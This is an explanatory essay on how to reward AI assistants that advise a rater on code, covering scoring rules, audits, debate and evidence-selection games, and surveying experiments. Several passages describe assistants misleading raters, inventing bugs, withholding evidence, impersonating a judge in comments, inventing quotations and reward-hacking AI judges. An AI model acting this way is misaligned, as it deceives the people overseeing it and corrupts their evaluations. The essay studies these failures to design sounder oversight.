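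An assistant rewarded for correct verdicts gets the highest reward in either of the last two rows, while one given a share of the company's gain gets it in either of the first two. Only the Brier score rewards the second row more than every other row.

The Brier score also works when the developers don't know the company's stakes, because a rater with the right probability can apply any threshold to it. But small errors barely raise the assistant's expected loss, even when they change the verdict. If the assistant puts the probability at 0.85 and the rater says 0.9, the assistant's expected loss rises by only 0.0025, while the company accepts code on which it expects to lose 0.5. As in Boutilier's scheme, the developers could choose a score that penalizes errors more heavily near the threshold.

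Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a language model with a reward of this kind. In their example, a model writes a clinical note, and a doctor uses it to forecast the patient's diagnosis before choosing a treatment. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. If the model is right only 60 per cent of the time, a note that gives its diagnosis a 60 per cent chance can therefore earn more than a confident one.

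Ideally, Band and colleagues would have rewarded the model according to how users' real decisions turned out, but those results are hard to trace to a particular text. Instead, they used existing collections of questions with known answers and asked the model to write a paragraph on each question's subject. They also assume that the text can't change the answer, so their set-up is action-neutral.

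### When the company tests only the code it accepts

Sometimes the company finds out whether code works only by using it, so it never learns whether the code it doesn't use would have worked. This is the same problem as with the untested wind farm. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists this selective observation as the typical risk of rewards based on verified outcomes.

Suppose the assistant reports a probability, the rater accepts if it is at least 0.9, and the company can score the report only if the rater accepts. Reports of 0.2 and 0.7 both lead the rater to decline, so, as with Ann and Ben, no reward can make honesty the only best choice both for an assistant that believes 0.2 and for one that believes 0.7.

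The assistant may also influence the verdict. Suppose its reward for accepted code is 1 minus the squared error of its report. If its belief is below 0.9, the best report that gets the code accepted is exactly 0.9.

| Assistant's belief | Highest expected reward if the rater accepts | Company's expected gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 | −7.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | −2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

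If the assistant gets no reward for declined code, it does best when the rater accepts everything. Even code that it gives no chance of working brings a reward of 0.19 if accepted. If the reward for declined code is 1, the assistant does best when the rater declines everything except code that it is certain will work. In ordinary forecasting, adding a constant to the score doesn't change the forecaster's incentives, but here the reward for declined code determines which verdict is better for the assistant.

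A fee of 0.91 for declined code leads to the right verdict, because an honest assistant expects the same reward from accepted code when its belief is 0.9, and more only when its belief is higher. The reward is then quasi-strictly proper, like Othman and Sandholm's, so a company would learn nothing about which declined code was worth repairing. The fee also has to match the rater's threshold, so a rater with a different threshold would need a different fee.

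Random audits give the assistant a reason to be honest about declined code too. Suppose the company tests one in ten pieces of declined code and multiplies those rewards by ten. The same inverse-probability scoring made the lottery between solar and wind work. An assistant that puts the probability of success at 0.7 then expects a reward of 0.79 for reporting it honestly, even though the rater declines the code. It expects 0.75 for reporting 0.9 and 0.54 for reporting 0.2.

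Audits are usually much easier to accept here than in the choice of a power plant, because the company only has to test the bad code somewhere safe, not use it. This also makes a promise to audit at random easier to believe.

Rewarding the assistant with a share of the company's gain requires no audits. The company's gain from declined code is zero by definition, so the assistant gets nothing for it whether or not it would have worked. If the assistant believes the code has a 0.7 chance of working, its expected reward from acceptance is negative, so it does better if the rater declines. But the company again learns nothing about the quality of the declined code.

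The company could also use two assistants and Hudson's joint scoring. It would accept the code if either assistant reports at least 0.9, then score each assistant by the other's squared error minus its own. If both believe the chance is 0.7 and one claims 0.9, the exaggeration lowers that assistant's expected score by 0.04. If the chance is 0.95 and one assistant reports 0.8, the other can get the code accepted by honestly reporting 0.95, for an expected score of about 0.02. As before, the guarantee requires both assistants to have the same information.

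### When the rater's later judgement is the answer key

For a lot of work, nobody has hidden tests or a known answer. The developers could let the rater think for longer and read more arguments, then treat the later judgement as the truth. They could score every verdict this way, but the assistant may influence that later judgement, which determines its reward.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* shows how this undermines a proper score. Suppose that if the assistant honestly reports 0.5, the later judgement has a 0.5 chance of being favourable, giving an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If reporting 0.7 raises that chance to 0.7, the expected loss falls to 0.21. This is performative prediction again, except that the forecast changes the rater's opinion instead of the code.

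The paper's remedy is settlement factorization, which separates the decision from the evaluation. The assistant's advice may influence the decision as much as it deserves to, but its report must not influence the judgement that sets its reward, except through the decision itself. For example, the developers could use a second rater who never sees the review, or a fresh copy of the rater if it is an AI. *Beyond Self-Resolution* warns that separate copies aren't enough if the evaluator sees a summary that the assistant wrote, and that copies of one model can share the same biases.

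Perfect separation is difficult, so the paper calculates how much influence an honest adviser's incentives can withstand. It compares the actual evaluation with an ideal one that the adviser can't influence. The leakage is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of possible judgements. Honesty remains the best choice if

cost of lying under the ideal evaluation > outside gain from lying + 2 × range of rewards × leakage.

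If rewards run from 0 to 1, the leakage is 0.05 and the assistant has no outside gain, the penalty for every lie must exceed 0.1. Half of that 0.1 allows for the assistant's influence on the evaluator, and the other half allows for pandering. For example, an evaluator who already prefers long programs may reward the assistant for praising them.

Larger rewards can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, but they don't help against leakage, because they increase the gain from manipulation and the loss from lying by the same factor. Random audits help by reducing the leakage. If the assistant loses only 0.06 by lying in the example, the developers can make honesty its best choice by using the ideal evaluation for more than 40 per cent of the code, chosen at random. The assistant's report must not affect the chance of an audit, or the assistant will lie where audits are rare.

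Combining many opinions into one answer can leave each adviser with little incentive to be honest. Suppose every adviser's reward depends on an answer decided by majority vote, and each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. With 11 advisers, one report changes the majority only if the other ten are evenly split, which has a probability of 0.10. If rewards run from 0 to 1, honesty therefore raises an adviser's expected reward by at most 0.10. With 51 advisers, it does so by at most 0.0014. *Beyond Self-Resolution* suggests rewarding each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others instead. The gain from honesty is then 0.32 with 11 advisers and about 0.40 with 51. But this also rewards advisers for sharing the others' mistakes, and they may collude.

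An evaluator who hasn't seen the assistant's review may be a poor judge, since the rater presumably needed the assistant's help. Some proposals therefore let AI systems influence the rater's later judgement, and try to set the rewards so that this influence leads the rater to the truth.

*AI safety via market making* proposes training two models together. One predicts what a person will finally think about a question, and the other looks for arguments that change the prediction as much as possible. They continue until no new argument changes the prediction. Developers then use the first model to answer questions, and its answers should match what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument.

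The post compares this with Katja Grace's proposal to buy the truth from a liar by paying for any information that changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano objected that the liar can earn more by releasing the information a little at a time. Suppose the liar has one piece of evidence that would raise a buyer's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and another that would then lower it to 0.4. If the payment equals the change in belief, the liar earns 0.7 for revealing them one after the other, but only 0.1 for revealing both at once. *AI safety via market making* therefore requires models that optimize only for the current step. It also acknowledges that false arguments might convince people more than true ones, in which case the process would settle on a false answer. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) explores a version with several language models.

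*Decision-Relevant Predictions* also rewards AI systems for changing the rater's decision, but limits them to choosing which information to show. A single assistant that earned more for a shorter review could leave out the one test the code fails, and the rater wouldn't know anything was missing. The paper proves that no reward for a single assistant can solve this for every way a rater might decide. Its solution is to ask another assistant for a second opinion.

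Suppose the first assistant may show the rater up to ten test results, and the second may then add more. Each set of results has a simplicity score, which is 1 minus a tenth of the number of tests. The first assistant receives

2 × (simplicity of its own set) − (simplicity of the final set),

minus 4 if the additions change the verdict. The second assistant receives the exact opposite. If the first shows two tests and the second adds nothing, the first earns 0.8 and the second loses 0.8. If the second adds three tests that make no difference, it loses 1.1. But if those three tests change the verdict, it earns 2.9.

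The second assistant therefore adds tests only if they will change the verdict. The first does best by showing the smallest set of results for which no added tests would change the verdict. In another version, the first assistant can reply with more tests and escape the penalty if they change the verdict back. It then does best by showing the smallest set that leads to the verdict the rater would reach with full information.

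Neither version needs an answer key, since the rewards depend only on how the rater reacts to more information. The test results are real, so deception is harder than in free argument. But a rater who misunderstands the results may still reach the wrong verdict, and the rewards won't correct it.

### Rewarding the conclusion but not the route to it

Even when the right answer is known and the score is proper, the assistant's reward depends only on what the rater concludes. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that a piece of code is broken, because the programmer's other work has been careless, but it can't find the bug. If the rater would otherwise accept the code, the assistant can get it rejected by inventing a convincing bug. If that verdict is correct, as it probably is, the assistant earns as much as it would for finding a real bug, even though the programmer may spend a day looking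 for the invented one.

A proper score can reward false numbers too. Some raters distrust an assistant's confidence and move every probability it gives halfway towards 0.5. If the assistant believes 0.7 and says so, the rater will state 0.6. The assistant gets a better score by claiming 0.9, because the rater will then state 0.7.

The assistant may also leave out evidence that it expects the rater to misinterpret. Suppose the rater starts by thinking that the code has a 0.8 chance of working, while the assistant thinks 0.5. The assistant then finds that the code passes a test that working code passes five times as often as broken code. This result raises the assistant's belief to 0.83, but it would raise the rater's to 0.95, and the rater would accept.

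An assistant with a share in the company's gain would withhold the result, because it thinks the code is still too risky. An assistant rewarded by the Brier score would also withhold it, because the rater's current estimate of 0.8 is much closer to the assistant's own 0.83 than the 0.95 the rater would reach after seeing the result. Withholding works only if the rater infers nothing from the assistant's silence.

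Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study advisers who want the same thing as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees more works harder to find information but reveals less of it. They conclude that the decision maker should choose an adviser with at least a slightly different opinion. A company might likewise prefer an assistant somewhat more sceptical than its rater, even though the assistant will sometimes hold back good news.

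Researchers who train AI judges have noticed a similar gap in rewards for correct verdicts. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that two judges that are equally likely to be right get the same reward even if they give very different reasons. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a judge of computer-using AI agents, observes that a correct verdict gets the same reward whether or not the judge gathered more evidence first.

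Both papers base the reward on more than whether the verdict is correct. *VeriCUA* gives a larger reward for a correct verdict reached without extra checks, to teach the judge to stop once it has enough evidence. *Judging the Justification* compares correct judgements by the quality of their reasons, including whether the reasons are sound and support the decision. A similar reward could discourage an assistant from inventing bugs, provided whoever assesses the reasons can tell an invented bug from a real one.

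## What have experiments with AI assistants and judges found?

An assistant rewarded for a rater's approval does best by exaggerating when the rater can't detect it. Researchers have seen models learn to do this with both human and AI raters.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained language models to answer questions and write programs. When the reward was an imperfect stand-in for human approval, the models learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers. For comparison, the paper also trained models that were rewarded only for matching the answer key or passing every test. Those models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, their explanations were generally unconvincing, which led evaluators to mark answers as "unsure". The theory also predicts this, because a model scored on its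 own answer gains nothing by helping anyone understand it.

### When the judge is another model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed the same process with an AI judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times without an answer key, and the reward was the share of the eight verdicts in which it judged the final answer correct. The judge could solve only about 67 per cent of the problems itself.

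Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6 per cent, then fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. The model learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the reward came from the answer key instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3 per cent.

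Skill at pleasing the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Some of these weaknesses are basic. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a solution is right until its last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The judge accepts it, although it is the stronger judge in the study. One model gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy when the answer key set the reward, and nothing when a judge did. Another model made no detectable gain with either, so a poor judge isn't always the reason a model fails to improve.

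In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model trained with rewards from a judge improved almost as much as one trained with the answer key. The judge's confidence was calibrated, meaning that answers it considered 80 per cent likely to be right were right about 80 per cent of the time. After training with this judge, the model solved 31 maths problems that it had previously failed in all four attempts, and lost 15 that it used to solve. With the answer key it gained 32 and lost 12, and with random rewards it gained 25 and lost 22. Another judge also improved the model, and the experiment didn't settle which judge was better. Training lasted only 100 steps, so the model might still have learned to fool the judge in a longer run.

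### Rewarding a critic for objecting

Debate makes two roles compete for the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The critic wrote an objection to each solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Accuracy now peaked at 74.7 per cent, closing 45 per cent of the gap between approval and the answer key. More importantly, it stayed near that peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so they need a reward that keeps working as training continues. However, peak accuracy rose by only about two points, and debate took longer to reach its peak.

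The critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others were told to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups picked at small flaws and rarely conceded. Solvers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore that instruction. These results support the theory's assumption that a trained model will follow its reward, at least when the reward conflicts with a line in its instructions.

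Debate also gave the critic a reason to fool the judge. In early trials, critics wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking.

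Another test used a weaker judge, which could not reason before it answered and was limited to fifty words. Critics then invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a single critique.

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also found that competition helped, but its evidence that rebuttal helped was weaker. When researchers trained models to win debates about a text, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although they had not rewarded the debaters for the judge's accuracy. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. But when the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, it was right 77 per cent of the time, nearly as often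 as with debate.

A critic can also point out only the errors it can find. A dishonest solver might split a problem into many steps and make one mistake that neither model can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore proposes that the second model assign probabilities to the steps instead of identifying the wrong one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this method on long reasoning tasks and report misaligned incentives, even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

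### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how accurate a judge's approval would be as a reward, with and without a critic. They didn't train any models. In both cases, a model stronger than the judge proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and argued for it. The critic could agree or disagree. The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

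| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
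| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge checked the critic's objections and approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

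Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's raw ability didn't predict where debate would help, but their later post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds a maths task, says the judge needs some minimum capability. They also found that further rounds of argument added no benefit beyond the first critique. This is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' result with the weakened judge, because a reply that rarely changes a verdict may still discourage critics from inventing errors during training.

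### Rewarding what the judge comes to believe

Debate rewards the critic for winning, but Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding it when the judge's verdict matched the answer key. With the solver held fixed, the critic had to persuade the judge to accept right solutions and reject wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. In a separate run, the critic learned to classify the solutions itself fairly easily, so it could tell which verdict was right but struggled to get the judge to reach it. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. The theory identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but not how long a model will take to learn it.

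Band and colleagues had more success using a proper score of the reader's forecasts as the reward. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, in two stages. In the first stage, Llama wrote several paragraphs on each topic, and another model summarized them, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to imitate the summaries. In the second stage, a small network read Llama's paragraphs and forecast the answers to trivia questions, and Llama's reward was the logarithmic score of those forecasts.

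The researchers then gave the paragraphs to human readers, who had to forecast the answers without using their own knowledge. The average gap between the readers' confidence and their accuracy was 0.116, compared with 0.404 for a version of Llama that had been rewarded for including the correct answer. The readers were right about equally often with both models, 60.1 and 59.6 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement came from the first stage, which had reduced the gap to 0.163. The trained model also did better at writing biographies, a task it hadn't practised.

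This is good evidence that a scoring rule can work through a reader. But the readers mostly had to pick percentages out of the text and had no views of their own to defend, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the rule would work with stubborn or distrustful readers.

Some later work scores the model directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies a proper scoring rule to the confidence a model states in its answer, and *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence in longer texts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) still consider how readers interpret the text, but don't train on a reward. They treat a word such as "probably" as the range of probabilities that different people might take it to mean, then rewrite the finished text to convey the right confidence. This improved calibration by up to 58 per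 cent.

The choice of scoring rule also matters more in training than for an ideal adviser. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains the same model with each of five strictly proper rules, using the same data and number of steps. All five rules reward honesty, but the resulting forecasters differed. The one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the most reliable probabilities.

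### Choosing which facts to show

In all these experiments, the assistants could write almost anything. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, by Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, assistants can only choose which facts the judge sees, and they should show no more than the judge needs.

Paying one assistant to do this fails for much the same reason as paying Ann and Ben to be honest about wind. Some raters would reach the same verdict whatever they saw, so the ideal assistant would show them nothing. With these raters, showing nothing must therefore earn more than any other report. But if the assistant hides a failed test that would have changed another rater's verdict, that rater acts just like one whose verdict no evidence would change, and the assistant collects the same top reward. The principal could tell the two cases apart only by looking at the evidence it wanted to avoid examining, or by writing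 its whole way of deciding into the payment formula.

The second-opinion mechanism from the previous section is meant to prevent such omissions by adding a rival assistant, and the rebuttal mechanism lets the first assistant reply. Suppose a rater would accept some code if shown no test results. Seeing one failed test would make the rater reject it, but another result shows that the test was faulty. As before, each result shown lowers the simplicity score by a tenth.

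With only a second opinion, an assistant that shows nothing expects its rival to reveal the failed test, and ends up with

2 × 1 − 0.9 − 4 = −2.9.

The assistant does better by revealing the fault in the test at the start. It then earns 0.9, because the failed test can no longer change the verdict.

With a rebuttal, the first assistant receives four times the simplicity of its original set, minus twice that of its rival's set, plus that of the final set. It gains another 4 if it reverses a change in the verdict, and loses 8 if the verdict stays changed. It can now safely show nothing. If its rival reveals the failed test, the first assistant replies with the fault and earns

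4 × 1 − 2 × 0.9 + 0.8 + 4 = 7.

The rival would lose 7 if it spoke but only 3 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent. The rater reaches the right verdict without reading anything. A rater who might later come across the failed test alone would be safer with the second-opinion mechanism.

For training, the researchers used a version in which a single model plays every turn. On each turn, the model receives the previous set of facts and may repeat, extend or replace it. Simpler sets earn a higher reward. The model gets a bonus if its additions change the judge's decision, and a penalty if the next turn's additions change the decision again. It has no memory of earlier turns, so it can't collude with itself.

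### Recognizing a digit from 35 pixels

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. The judge was a small network that could recognize partly hidden digits. Another network saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. The researchers counted the decision as changed if at least 25 percentage points of the judge's probability moved between digits.

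After 400 training steps, the network revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge named the digit correctly more than 98.5 per cent of the time. When the network had to choose one set of pixels for two images at once, it revealed 54.3 on average, and the judge was similarly accurate on each digit. Irving and colleagues ran an earlier experiment of this kind in 2018, with a judge that saw only six pixels. That judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one.

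In theory, the final set should be one that no further pixels could overturn. The researchers tested this by adding up to 32 pixels, each chosen to move the judge's decision as far as possible. They called a set stable if the decision survived and matched the judge's decision on the full image. Most sets weren't stable, so the researchers made the training stricter:

| Training for single images | Average pixels | Stable sets |
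|---|---|---|
| Original penalty, averaged over four possible replies | 31.4 | 40.7% |
| Full penalty if any of the four replies changes the decision | 36.3 | 46.3% |
| Eight replies instead of four | 37.9 | 55.5% |
| As above, but a 10-point shift counts as a change | 54.5 | 78.4% |
| As above, but a 3-point shift counts as a change | 71.5 | 90.6% |

For pairs of images, only 17.9 per cent of the original sets were stable. Stricter training raised this to 83.5 per cent, but the average set grew from 46.6 to 125.9 pixels. The small sets were therefore usually enough for the right answer but didn't have the protection against omissions that the theorem guarantees. A trained rival often misses decision-changing pixels that an ideal rival would always find.

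The shape of the reward curve also affected training, although according to the theorem any reward that rises as the set gets smaller should work. On images reduced to 196 pixels, a reward that fell by the same amount for every pixel led to sets of 56.7 pixels, compared with 15.1 for a reward that fell most steeply around the sizes the researchers wanted.

### Choosing tests for a piece of code

The second set of experiments is closer to the code reviews discussed earlier. An assistant saw a short programming problem and two flawed solutions, and proposed tests to show which was better. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the problem and the test results but not the code.

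The researchers first changed only the instructions to the assistant, Claude Opus 5. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then chose correctly less often. Describing the second-opinion or rebuttal game and asking the assistant to play it well led to fewer tests and more correct choices than the ordinary requests did. In one check with 100 pairs of solutions, an assistant that had read the rebuttal game's rewards proposed 2.5 tests on average, and the judge was right 86 per cent of the time.

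This experiment included no second assistant and gave no rewards, so it tested whether a capable model can work out a good strategy from a description of the game. The researchers acknowledge that a better-worded ordinary request might work as well.

They then trained eight open models on the actual rewards, with each model also serving as its own judge:

| Model | Number of tests after training | Judge's accuracy |
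|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | Rose considerably | Little change |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Fell considerably | Little change |
| Granite 4.2 30B | Fell considerably | Little change |
| Nemotron 3 30B | Fell considerably | Fell significantly |
| Nemotron 3 120B | Rose slightly | Little change |
| Nemotron 3 550B | Fell slightly | Little change |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Fell considerably | Little change |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Fell slightly | Little change |

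Hudson, Sosis and Petrov suggest that the smallest model couldn't learn the game, while the most capable ones already chose tests well and had little room to improve. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. For the models in between, training mostly made the evidence shorter without making the judge more accurate. The experiments also didn't include a single assistant working alone and rewarded for brevity, so they don't show how often one would hide a decisive test.

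### The untested option is still untested

In all of these experiments, the researchers could check every maths answer, digit and program, whatever the judge decided. None of them reproduces the problem of the wind farm that nobody builds, where the forecast can't be checked. It therefore remains unknown whether a language model would learn to steer a judge towards predictable options, or whether random audits or a share in the result would prevent it.

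The experiments also don't test the earlier prediction that rewarding every correct verdict equally leads advisers to exaggerate when some mistakes are worse than others. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with correct verdicts could test this if it were changed so that the judge accepted only solutions to which it gave at least a 90 per cent chance of being right. Researchers could then see whether the critic learned to oversell solutions to which it gave a 70 per cent chance.
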